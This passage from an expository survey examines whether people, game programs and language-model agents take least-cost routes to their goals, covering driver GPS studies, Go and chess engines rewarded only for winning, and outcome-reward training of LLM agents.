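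The correlation of 0.97 measures how closely the model agrees with human observers, not how often those observers were right about the aliens. The same model could still describe what people expect of drivers even if drivers usually ignored the shortest route.

### Predicting from a goal or from a table of rewards

People in the maze experiments had to work out the goal, but Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, told people the objective and asked them to predict the behaviour. They recruited 15 people online, most without training in AI, and gave each person three tasks. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger without running out of battery.

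For each task, people saw the objective as a goal and as a reward function. The goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. The reward function was a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. People then chose which of three films showed what the robot or car would do.

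In Rani and colleagues' study, participants chose the right film 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45. They also took about as long with each. The researchers had expected goals to be easier to interpret, and 13 of the 15 participants said they were.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, watching a film and stating an objective that would produce the behaviour in it. Only 18 per cent of their goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of their reward functions. The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only partway through. For example, someone might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" for a film in which the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. Including this step in an outcome goal makes the goal impossible to achieve, whereas a reward function can give points for steps along the way.

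When Rani and colleagues changed the films to highlight facts that became false, five new participants gave correct goals 73 per cent of the time and correct reward functions 67 per cent. The original difference may therefore have come partly from how the films presented the facts.

The prediction task had a single right answer because Rani and colleagues defined it as the best way to meet the objective, which for a goal means the plan with the fewest steps. People would have to assume that the agent takes the fewest steps to choose correctly between two films that both end in the goal. They don't need that assumption to reject a film that misses the goal. A test in which every film reached the goal would show more clearly what people add to a goal when they predict the steps. The tasks were also small, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each, and the result of every action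 was certain. People may find one form of objective much easier than the other when there is more to keep track of.

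## Measurements of the routes and movements people choose

Observers tend to expect people to take the most efficient route to a place. To test whether people do, researchers use records of real trips. They compute the most efficient route between each trip's start and end and compare it with the one the person took.

### Drivers and the fastest route

In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS receivers in the cars of randomly recruited residents of Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks. They used these cars' travel times to work out how long each road took to drive, then computed the fastest route for each trip.

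| Trips | Exactly on the fastest route | Off it for at most 10% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 34% | 40% |
| Commutes | 13.5% | 21.7% |

The figures for all trips overstate how well the least-cost rule predicts routes, because many short trips have only one sensible route. The rule did worst on trips where the start and destination were about 20 miles apart in a straight line. Only about 5 per cent of drivers followed the fastest route on those.

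Most drivers lost little time, though. About half the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than 5 minutes longer. Five minutes is still a noticeable delay in a region where the average commute is 24 minutes, and about 30 per cent of commutes took at least 20 per cent longer than necessary. The rule therefore predicts how long people will travel much better than it predicts which roads they will use. On the map with one bridge, a driver who goes by C takes a different route from the one the rule predicts but arrives only a minute later.

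Some of these drivers may have had another goal. Zhu and Levinson counted a trip as finished when the engine was off or the car had stopped for long enough, so they could miss a brief stop to drop off a child at school. The quickest route that passes the school may be a slow route to work.

It is also unclear whether people choose routes to minimise travel time. Zhu and Levinson describe two earlier studies in which people reported their own routes. Among staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 37 per cent followed the fastest route and 22 per cent the shortest. In Turin, 43 per cent followed the fastest and 54 per cent the shortest. Tang, Levinson and Cheng also found that most travellers took routes slower than the fastest one, and that this depended partly on trip length, the number of turns and the driver's age.

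Noisy rationality allows for slower routes, but an observer must list the routes the driver might take before using its formula. Zhu and Levinson tested four common methods of making such lists on 657 trips to work by 95 people. The methods missed most of the routes that people took. A model that relies on one of these lists gives every missing route a probability of zero, whatever its noise level.

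Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars in four European cities for 18 months and recorded 92,419 trips. They compared each driver's routes with up to three suggestions from an online routing service that takes typical traffic into account. For about 53 per cent of the journeys that drivers made regularly, the driver's favourite route was not the service's first suggestion. For about 34 per cent, none of the driver's routes matched any of the suggestions. Lima and colleagues point out that the suggestions are best only by the service's own estimates, so some drivers may have known better routes.

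These drivers still used a single route throughout the 18 months for a third of their regular journeys. When they made a journey more than 20 times, one route tended to dominate. An observer who has seen a driver's earlier trips can therefore often predict the next one without knowing what the driver is trying to minimize, but this doesn't help when the driver goes somewhere new.

The detours were also limited. Most of the positions that Lima and colleagues recorded lay inside a narrow ellipse whose foci were the start and the destination. The distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add up to the same total, so a driver who stays inside a narrow ellipse never goes far out of the way. The ellipses had much the same shape for short and long trips within a city. An observer can use this to rule out places that a driver is unlikely to pass through, even without knowing the route.

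### Walking towards the destination

For people on foot, the shortest route is usually also the fastest, so distance seems a natural quantity for them to minimise. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, tested whether they do so, using smartphone records from Boston and San Francisco. They computed the shortest route for each walk from a public street map. To exclude sightseeing, exercise and errands with several stops, they dropped walks more than 80 per cent longer than the shortest route. They also dropped very short walks and walks in a straight line. This left about 355,000 walks by 12,251 people.

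People consistently took routes longer than the shortest ones. The relative difference in length grew with the distance between start and destination up to about a kilometre, and only slightly after that.

One possible explanation is that people want the shortest route but misjudge how long each street is. Bongiorno and colleagues show that if these errors are random, however large, each route should be equally popular in both directions, because it contains the same streets either way. They tested this on people who had often walked between the same two places. The routes out and back differed significantly for 32 per cent of the pairs of places in Boston and 24 per cent in San Francisco, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Random errors about distance therefore can't be the whole explanation. According to Trafton (2021), in *How the brain navigates cities*, Carlo Ratti, the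 study's senior author, had noticed as a student that he walked to his office one way and back another.

Bongiorno and colleagues propose a cost that depends on direction. For each street, they multiply its length l by the angle θ between the street and a straight line to the destination:

cost of a route = Σ |θ| × l

A street that points straight at the destination adds no penalty, while one at right angles to that direction adds about 1.57 per metre, because a right angle is π/2 radians. In one example, a 935-metre route has a total penalty of 516 and a 938-metre route has a total of 400. The rule predicts the longer route because it points more directly at the destination and so has the lower penalty.

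A rectangular block shows why this rule can predict different routes out and back. Suppose that a woman's home and office are at opposite corners of a block measuring 400 by 300 metres, so that both ways round are 700 metres long, and that we measure the angle at the start of each street. If she sets out along a long side, she walks 400 metres at 37 degrees to the line to her destination, and multiplying the distance by the angle in radians gives 257. If she sets out along a short side, she walks 300 metres at 53 degrees, which gives 278. Either way, her second street points straight at the destination and adds nothing to the total. The rule therefore predicts that she starts along a long side both in the morning and in the evening, and so passes a different corner on the way home.

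To compare the two rules fairly, Bongiorno and colleagues added random errors to both. For places 150 metres apart, the direction rule gave the actual route a higher probability than the distance rule did in 68 per cent of walks. At 1 kilometre this fell to 53 per cent, nearly an even split. The researchers suggest that people switch towards saving distance on longer walks, where a detour takes more effort. These percentages compare the rules with each other but don't measure how often either predicted the right route.

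The study's model picks the route with the lowest total penalty, as a shortest-path model does, but the penalty isn't simply distance. It adds up the penalty over whole routes and assumes that people know the map accurately, so it requires about as much planning as finding the shortest path. Ratti says that pointing yourself towards your destination is much easier for the brain than calculating the shortest path. That would be true of someone who just took the street that pointed most nearly the right way at each corner, but the model doesn't work that way. The study gives good evidence that pedestrians don't just minimize distance, but it doesn't show how they work out where to go.

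### Costs learned from taxi drivers

Researchers can try to learn the cost from the routes instead of guessing it. Ziebart and colleagues did this for 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using the maximum-entropy method of inferring costs from behaviour. They described each route by its road types, speeds, number of lanes and turns. They learned a single set of costs for all the drivers from a fifth of the trips and used it to predict the other 7,403. They compared these predictions with the prediction that drivers would take the fastest route, estimating driving times from the speed of each road.

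*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using about 110 million trips to learn the costs and 10 million trips from different dates to test them.

| Trips | Measure | Fastest route | Learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | 72% | 79% |
| Pittsburgh taxis | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct | 43% | 53% |
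| Google Maps users | Trips predicted exactly | 39% | 50% |

The learned weights for turns and motorways did better on trips that the programs had not seen before. They are more useful than a list of past routes because they can also predict trips to new destinations.

But part of the improvement may come from better estimates of driving time, so it doesn't show that the taxi drivers cared about anything other than time. Ziebart and colleagues estimated driving times from the speed of each road, which leaves out the delay at a junction or a left turn. Their model learned penalties for turns and a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every stretch of road, which made routes with many short stretches less attractive. A driver who wanted only to save time might avoid such routes too.

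The result doesn't show that the program found the drivers' real preferences, since many different weights make the same routes best. It also depends on how the program assumes drivers choose. Two other methods learned weights from the same trips under different assumptions about choice. One predicted at least 90 per cent of the distance on 47 per cent of trips, and the other did so on 51 per cent.

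The Google Maps figures are also limited because all the trips came from people who were using the app for directions. Some of them may have taken a route because the app suggested it, in which case the program was partly predicting the app's suggestions.

### Moving a hand to a target

Someone reaching for a cup has even more choice than a driver. The hand can take infinitely many paths to the same final position, and can vary its speed in infinitely many ways along each one. Yet when people reach for a target on a table, their hands usually follow a nearly straight path, speeding up smoothly and then slowing down. Researchers have proposed several quantities that people might be minimizing, which would explain this pattern.

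Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed in "The Coordination of Arm Movements" (1985) that people make the smoothest movement possible. They measured smoothness by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The cost of a movement is its squared jerk, added up from start to finish. For a hand that starts and ends at rest, the movement with the lowest cost follows a straight line. After a fraction s of the time, the hand has covered this fraction of the distance:

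10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵

The hand therefore covers about 10 per cent of the distance in the first quarter of the time and half of it in the first half. Its top speed, reached midway, is 1.875 times its average speed. This pattern fits many simple reaches well, but the model needs the movement's duration as an input, and it predicts the same path for a heavy arm as for a light one.

It would also be odd for people to care about smoothness itself, since a jerky movement can get the cup just as well. Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert gave a more practical reason for smooth movements in "Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning" (1998). The signals that control our muscles are noisier when they are larger. Harris and Wolpert assume that, in the time available, people choose the signals that make the hand's final position vary as little as possible. Sudden changes of speed need large signals,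 so the most accurate movements are also smooth.

This model also explains why people slow down when they need to be accurate. According to Fitts's law, the time an aimed movement takes grows with the logarithm of the distance divided by the target's width. If halving the width adds a tenth of a second, halving it again adds another tenth. Harris and Wolpert derive this trade-off from the noise, since a faster movement needs larger signals and so ends less accurately. The smoothness model doesn't predict it, because the quantity it minimizes doesn't depend on the size of the target or the chance of missing it.

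Both models choose a whole movement in advance. In "Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination" (2002), Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan instead look for the best policy, which uses what the person sees and feels to adjust the movement as it happens. This policy minimizes a combination of errors in the task and the effort of controlling the muscles. Corrections take effort and add noise, so the best policy corrects deviations only if they affect the goal.

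Suppose you have to press on a surface with two fingers, using a total force of 10 newtons. You plan to press with 5 newtons each, but one finger is pressing with 6. To restore the plan, you would reduce that finger's force by 1. If only the total matters, you can reduce each finger's force by 0.5, leaving 5.5 and 4.5. When effort grows with the square of each correction, the second way takes half the effort, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while 1² = 1. If you correct this way over many attempts, the two forces will vary a good deal while their total stays close to 10.

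The three models are hard to tell apart when people reach for a target undisturbed, because all of them predict smooth movements with a single peak in speed. Pushing the hand off course reveals more. In "Influence of the behavioral goal and environmental obstacles on rapid feedback responses" (2012), Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott had people reach for either a small dot or a wide bar while, on some trials, a robot pushed their arm to one side. People steered back to the dot, but when the target was a bar, they went on to a different place on it. Their muscles responded differently to the two targets as little as 70 milliseconds after the push.

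Todorov and Jordan's model predicts these corrections, since any place on the bar achieves the goal. They are difficult to explain if people plan one path and try to return to it after each push. But people could still be maximizing smoothness, because someone who planned a new smoothest path after each push might also head for a different part of the bar. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people plan than about what they optimize.

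### Can a cost always be found afterwards?

A sceptic may object that no observed route could prove these researchers wrong. When people don't take the shortest route, the researchers say that people were minimizing time, and when people don't take the fastest, that they were avoiding turns. If researchers may choose the cost after seeing the route, they can make any of the four direct routes from S to G the lowest-cost one, so the claim that people minimize a cost rules out almost nothing.

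*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes two drivers who did not take the fastest route, which would have taken 11.5 minutes. According to its model, the first driver expected the fastest route to take 25.9 minutes and the chosen one 17.7, and the second expected them to take 18.3 and 12.0. Each driver therefore took the route that seemed quickest. The paper suggests that both drivers probably overestimated the delay where they would have had to merge with other traffic.

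This may be right, and it follows Popper's advice to blame the model first. But if we infer what drivers believe from the routes they take, we can't also use those routes as evidence that they minimize time. We could instead ask the drivers how long they think each route takes, or see whether they also avoid other places where they would have to merge.

The best reply to the sceptic is to fix what people are assumed to minimise, then predict what they will do under new conditions. Izawa, Rane and colleagues did something close to this in "Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization" (2008). People reached for a target while holding a robot's handle, which pushed their hand sideways, harder the faster the hand moved. Someone who wants the smoothest hand path should learn to cancel the push and move in a straight line again, whereas someone who wants to be accurate with little effort should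 curve slightly against the push at first, as if overcompensating for it. With practice, people's movements did curve this way.

The model also predicted that people would stop overcompensating if the strength of the push varied unpredictably, and they did. The researchers kept the same kind of cost function and changed only the forces on the hand, so they did not need a new preference to explain each result. But they still had to choose how much weight to give accuracy and effort, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the changes more strongly than their exact size.

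The program learned separate costs for Google Maps users in different regions of the world, and each region's costs predicted trips less well in the other regions. Drivers in different places may want different things, but the learned costs can also reflect a fact about one place rather than a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave it a large bonus. This improved its predictions, but the drivers had no special liking for the road and simply knew that it was open.

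Even within one city, a model of how people weigh routes may fit some trips better than others. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025) used smartphone locations to study how people in Tokyo choose railway routes. It found that the pattern of choices was generally stable, but that behaviour varied significantly with where people started and where they were going. Changing trains also affected route choices much as traffic lights affect car trips, by making journey times cluster around two values instead of one. A model that assumes a single typical delay, with equal chances of being early or late, would misjudge how travellers see these journeys.

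## Game-playing programs rewarded only for winning

Researchers who record people's routes and movements must infer what those people are minimizing, but the goal of a Go or chess program is known because a programmer specified it. Many of the strongest programs learned by playing against themselves with an *outcome reward*, a training signal based only on the final result of an attempt. How these programs play once they are winning shows which choices this goal does not determine.

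### Winning by half a point or by twenty

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. White, who moves second, usually receives 7.5 bonus points, and the half point prevents ties. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading professionals, estimates the probability of winning after each possible move. Leela Zero, an open-source program, uses the same method. Both programs count a win by half a point the same as a win by twenty, so two moves that are both certain to win have the same value, even if one of them gives away ten points.

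In practice, the estimates are rarely equal, but they can be too close for a program to tell apart. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe the probability of winning with a curve:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

The lead includes any bonus points, and β is larger when the result is more settled. With β = 0.5, a move that keeps a 20-point lead wins with probability 99.995 per cent, and one that lets the lead shrink to 10 points still wins with probability 99.3 per cent.

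AlphaGo was known for playing weak moves late in the game and winning by small margins. Indifference to the margin explains the small margins only if something also makes the lead shrink. The likely cause is that most moves in a won position lose some points, so a program that ignores points tends to give some away. Once the lead is small, losing more points would lower the probability of winning, so the program plays accurately again.

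Rewarding the program for its score instead would create a different problem, which Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) describe in an earlier paper, also called *SAI*. Suppose one move wins by half a point nine times in ten and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average of 0.4 points. Another wins by 40 points three times in ten and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of 5. A program that maximizes its average score chooses the second move and loses most of its games.

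Their program, SAI, still estimates its probability of winning, but can do so for any number of bonus or penalty points. When it is ahead, it can evaluate moves as if it had to give up part of its lead. With a penalty of 15 points, the winning probabilities of the two moves in the first example are 92 and 8 per cent, so the program can easily tell them apart.

In July 2019, Morandin and colleagues compared SAI with Leela Zero on a small 9 by 9 Go board. Each program played 200 games as White against the same weaker opponent, an early version of SAI that was still better than a strong amateur. The researchers picked 20 of each program's wins at random and removed the programs' names. Two strong amateurs, working separately, then estimated the final scores and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

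| Program | Games won | Average winning margin | Games with no suboptimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 200 of 200 | 6.3 points | 11 of 20 |
| SAI | 194 of 200 | 16.0 points | 18 of 20 |

The amateurs' estimates differed by only 1.5 points on average. But Leela Zero and SAI are different networks with different training, so their goals may not explain the whole gap. A better comparison uses the same SAI networks and changes only what they maximize. These are the results for three strong networks playing White against the same weaker opponent:

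| What the networks maximized | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| The same, averaged over penalties from zero up to one that makes the game even | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| Probability of winning with the penalty that makes the game even | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The first change more than doubled the margin and barely reduced the number of wins, so the networks could have won by more all along. With the second change, they won many fewer games, and their share of wins as Black against equally strong opponents fell from 30 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

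### A chess network with too many ways to win

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play chess without looking ahead. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the percentage chance of winning after every legal move. The networks learned to predict these percentages from the position alone and played the move with the highest prediction. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people.

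When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100 per cent chance of winning. In one game, a small version of their network could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another. Both moves fell into the highest of its 128 categories, and it played the slower one.

A mate in five still wins, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, like the driver who goes back and forth between B and D while G stays within reach. Longer games give the network more chances to make a mistake, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won. If each extra move carried a 1 per cent risk of a serious mistake, the risk over fifty extra moves would be about 40 per cent.

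The researchers added a rule for these positions. If the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. Because Stockfish looks ahead, it is more likely to keep to one plan.

The program also has to account for the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's input is only the current position, so it lacks the information needed to detect a repetition, and no tie-breaking rule would have supplied it. The program therefore checks the record of the game and sets the value of any move that would trigger the draw to 50 per cent.

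### Predicting how long the game will last

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, does look ahead, but it also used to take a long time to finish won games. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, the programmer Oliver Brausch posted a game from May 2020 in which Leela beat Stockfish. He considered the game won from move 40, but Leela didn't give checkmate until move 192. It promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, and later let the enemy king take its knight for nothing. This left Leela with a king and rook against a lone king, and it took 49 moves to give checkmate in an ending where the stronger side can force mate in at most 16.

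A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Leela finished just in time. Brausch remarked that it played such endings properly only when a draw under this rule was close. We would expect this from a program rewarded only for winning, since delay doesn't matter until it puts the win at risk. Leela's evaluation fell from about 70 pawns to about 7 as the limit approached, then rose sharply when it found the mate.

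Leela's developers were already working on the problem. That month, in *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), they announced the "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. They hoped it would make the program take the shorter route to a win and do less "shuffling", their word for aimless moves. Brausch's game used the previous version.

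### Endgame tables with and without a measure of progress

Programs can look up the right answer for positions with few pieces. The Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man published in 2013, cover every position with up to six pieces. Bojun Guo extended them to seven in 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*.

Each type of ending has two files. The first records whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. De Man's notes in *syzygy1/tb* explain that programs consult this file while looking ahead, to see which endings to aim for. Once such an ending is on the board, the first file is no longer enough. With a king and queen against a king, most queen moves keep the win, so the resulting positions all have the same entry. A program that used only this file could move its queen back and forth until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw, even though every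 entry was correct, because the file does not record how many of the fifty moves the players have used.

The second file gives the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. In the forum thread *New 6-piece tablebases*, a user thought a program needed to know the distance to checkmate. De Man, writing as "syzygy", replied, "All you need is the guarantee that you make progress towards the win." His second file provides this guarantee because every capture leaves fewer pieces, every pawn move leaves a pawn further advanced, and every other move brings the next capture or pawn move closer. The pieces and pawn moves eventually run out, so a program that follows the file must reach checkmate.

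The route can look strange. H. G. Muller, another programmer in the discussion, gave the example of a king, queen and rook against a lone king. A program that minimizes the distance to a capture forces the lone king to take the queen, then wins with the rook, while one that minimizes the distance to checkmate keeps its queen. The two programs act differently even though they have the same goal and perfect information about which moves win.

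Minimizing the distance to checkmate can turn a won game into a draw. De Man points out that the shortest route to mate may include more than fifty consecutive moves without a capture or pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw.

### Indifference or error?

Even a perfect player has no reason to prefer a mate in three to a mate in thirty if it cares only about winning. The entries in the endgame tables are exact, yet they give every winning move the same value, so inefficient play is not just a fault of imperfect programs.

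The objection is right about games in which a program draws or loses from a winning position. Choosing between two equally good ways to win cannot cause that result, so the program must have made an error or lacked some information, such as how often a position has occurred.

Leela Zero's slack moves seem to reflect indifference, because it won all 200 games. A match between SAI and Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, supports this interpretation. Morandin and colleagues set SAI to maximize only its probability of winning, and it won the first game by 2.5 points. It then won two more games, with handicaps of 2 and then 4 points. This is only one opponent, but it suggests that SAI could have won the first game by more.

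Early versions of Leela Chess Zero also made plain errors. In *Missing Mates* (2018), Joseph Ellis reported that the program often misjudged simple mates in two or three moves. Failing to recognize a mate is different from being indifferent to it. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained shows both faults. It chose the mate in five out of indifference, because its training data gave both mates the same value, but it could lose a won game only by making a real mistake later.

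It can be hard to tell the two apart by watching. In the discussion where Brausch posted his game, one user complained that any proper program would have won an ending that Leela failed to win. Another looked up a position from that ending and found that it was a draw with best play. The first user replied that he had meant an earlier position, where Leela should have delayed an exchange of pieces. If he was right, the exchange was an error because it turned a win into a draw. Haque and colleagues (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used endgame tables to study Leela's play more systematically.

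### What current engines do

The leading engines now combine the goal of winning with a preference for shorter wins. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is stronger than any human even on old hardware. When a position is in the endgame tables, Stockfish first selects the moves that keep the win, then searches among them for the shortest mate, according to the project's guide *Syzygy tablebases*.

Stockfish also prefers shorter routes into the tables. It scores a won table position at 200 pawns, minus 0.01 for each move by either side needed to reach it. In Stockfish's explanation of its evaluation, a score of 199.50 means that the program can force a won table position in 25 moves by each side.

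The tables now make little difference to Stockfish's results. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Jouni Uski quotes a test of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish 17.1 with six-piece tables and the same program without them. The version without tables scored 49.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Leela Chess Zero still predicts how many moves are left. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. According to its *Engine parameters*, the program by default uses the length of the game only when this rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80. It then favours shorter wins and longer losses with a bonus of at most 0.03, which is worth 1.5 percentage points of winning probability if we ignore draws. Leela may therefore choose a slightly less certain win if it predicts that win will come sooner.

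## Language-model agents given a task to finish

Chess engines finish won games sooner when programmers give them a preference for shorter wins. A user can give a language model the same preference in one sentence. Many people now use these models as agents, which read a description of the task and the situation, write an action, read the result and write the next action, until they finish or run out of steps.

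### Crossing a grid in the fewest steps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent's moves with the shortest routes to its goal. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a square grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and answered with up, down, left or right.

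The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Obstacle density ranged from 0, an open floor, to 1, a maze with no circular paths. For each combination of size and density, the agent attempted ten grids, ten times each. Arghal and colleagues used a standard search program to find every move that lay on a shortest route, then calculated what share of the agent's moves were among them.

| Grid width | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
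|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a shortest route | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a shortest route | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

An observer could not have predicted the agent's moves this often, because several moves may be equally good. If the goal is four squares to the right and four squares down across an open floor, there are 70 shortest routes, and an agent that never wastes a step could take any of them. Mistakes also add up on larger grids. If each move independently had a 78.7 per cent chance of being good, an agent would make ten good moves in a row only about 9 per cent of the time.

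The instructions gave the agent both a goal and the rule that it should reach that goal in as few steps as possible. The experiment therefore tested how well the agent could follow the rule, but not whether an agent told only to reach the goal would take a short route by default. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the test without the rule.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

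An agent may take a poor route because it can't find a better one or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. MacDermott and colleagues had measured how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, whereas Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

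goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose towers built from randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm high, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. The model's score is 0.5, even if a perfect builder could reach 18 cm.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging four measurements halves that error. The researchers also gave each model the measuring job as a separate task to find out how well it could measure, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that good.

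All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

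Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, each extra measurement conflicts with a preference that the stated goal doesn't mention, and stopping early may be the model's best plan overall. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. But an observer who knows only the task can still wrongly expect a model to take more care than its training encourages.

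### Why outcome rewards leave the route open

Developers often train agents with outcome rewards. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes all the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

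Suppose two of four attempts fail and the other two succeed, one in 6 steps and one in 20. The successes get a reward of 1 and the failures 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The wasted steps in the longer success get the same advantage as the useful ones. If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from differences in their length. *PolicyTrim* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training therefore tends to stall once a model almost always succeeds, even if it still wastes steps.

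As in won chess games, a reward for the outcome alone discourages delay only when delay makes success less likely, for example when there is a step limit. If extra steps are harmless, the reward gives the agent no reason to give up a roundabout route it already tends to take.

*SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined individual steps in a simulated online shop. In successful attempts, 29.8 per cent of steps were mistakes, while in failed attempts, 42.4 per cent were correct. Training on the outcome alone would encourage those mistakes and discourage those correct steps.

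*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the same situations before and after training with outcome rewards. The two tasks were writing code and crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice.

| | Writing code | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose the better next step | 46.8% | 42.8% |
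| The same, just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after a mistake, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after a mistake, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model's next step was generally no better than the original model's, and on average slightly worse. It succeeded more often largely because it recovered better from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps, its advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed. An agent's higher success rate therefore doesn't imply that it will take a more direct route.

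### Rewarding shorter attempts

Developers who want shorter routes can add a reward for them. In SCOPE, Liu and colleagues give successful attempts a bonus that depends on how their length compares with other successes at the same task. If two attempts of T₁ and T₂ steps both succeed, the first one's score against the second is:

T₂¹⁰ / (T₁¹⁰ + T₂¹⁰)

An attempt with 10 steps scores 0.72 against one with 11, and 0.999 against one with 20. The score depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so an attempt with 100 steps also scores 0.72 against one with 110. This differs from the exponential formula for noisy rationality, which depends only on the difference.

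Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to do household tasks in a text-based world:

| Tasks | Training | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Outcome reward | 85.2% | 22.0 |
| Familiar | SCOPE | 99.2% | 7.7 |
| New | Outcome reward | 81.3% | 17.4 |
| New | SCOPE | 94.0% | 9.2 |

The bonus may account for only part of the improvement, because SCOPE also trains the model to find and correct its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller model, removing only the bonus lowered success from 98.4 to 93.0 per cent. The difference is small, at 7 attempts out of 128, but it suggests that rewarding brevity can make an agent more reliable as well as quicker.

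Rewarding an agent for finishing in fewer steps can also make it less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained a model to control a robot arm, giving it a reward of 1 for success plus the fraction of its step budget left unused. They then added a penalty for successful attempts that were much shorter or longer than the average success at the same task.

| Training | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
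| None of these rewards | 97.8% | 108.3 |
| Reward for success and saved steps | 93.7% | 81.7 |
| The same, with the penalty for unusual lengths | 97.5% | 61.6 |

When rewarded only for saving steps, the robot failed almost three times as often as before. Wang and colleagues explain that it sometimes finished very quickly by luck. Those attempts earned the highest rewards, so training encouraged shortcuts that the robot could not repeat reliably. The penalty made lucky attempts less rewarding, and the routes shortened more gradually.

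A strong reward for brevity can favour a risky route even when luck plays no part in training. Suppose the budget is 130 steps, success earns 1 plus the fraction of the budget saved, and failure earns 0. A careful route always succeeds in 100 steps, so its reward is 1 + 30/130 = 1.23. A hasty route takes 65 steps and fails one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.9 × (1 + 65/130) = 1.35. The agent should therefore take the hasty route, but it should take the careful one if saved steps count for less than about 0.46 times as much. The goal determines neither the weight of saved steps nor the penalty for failure in the least-cost rule.

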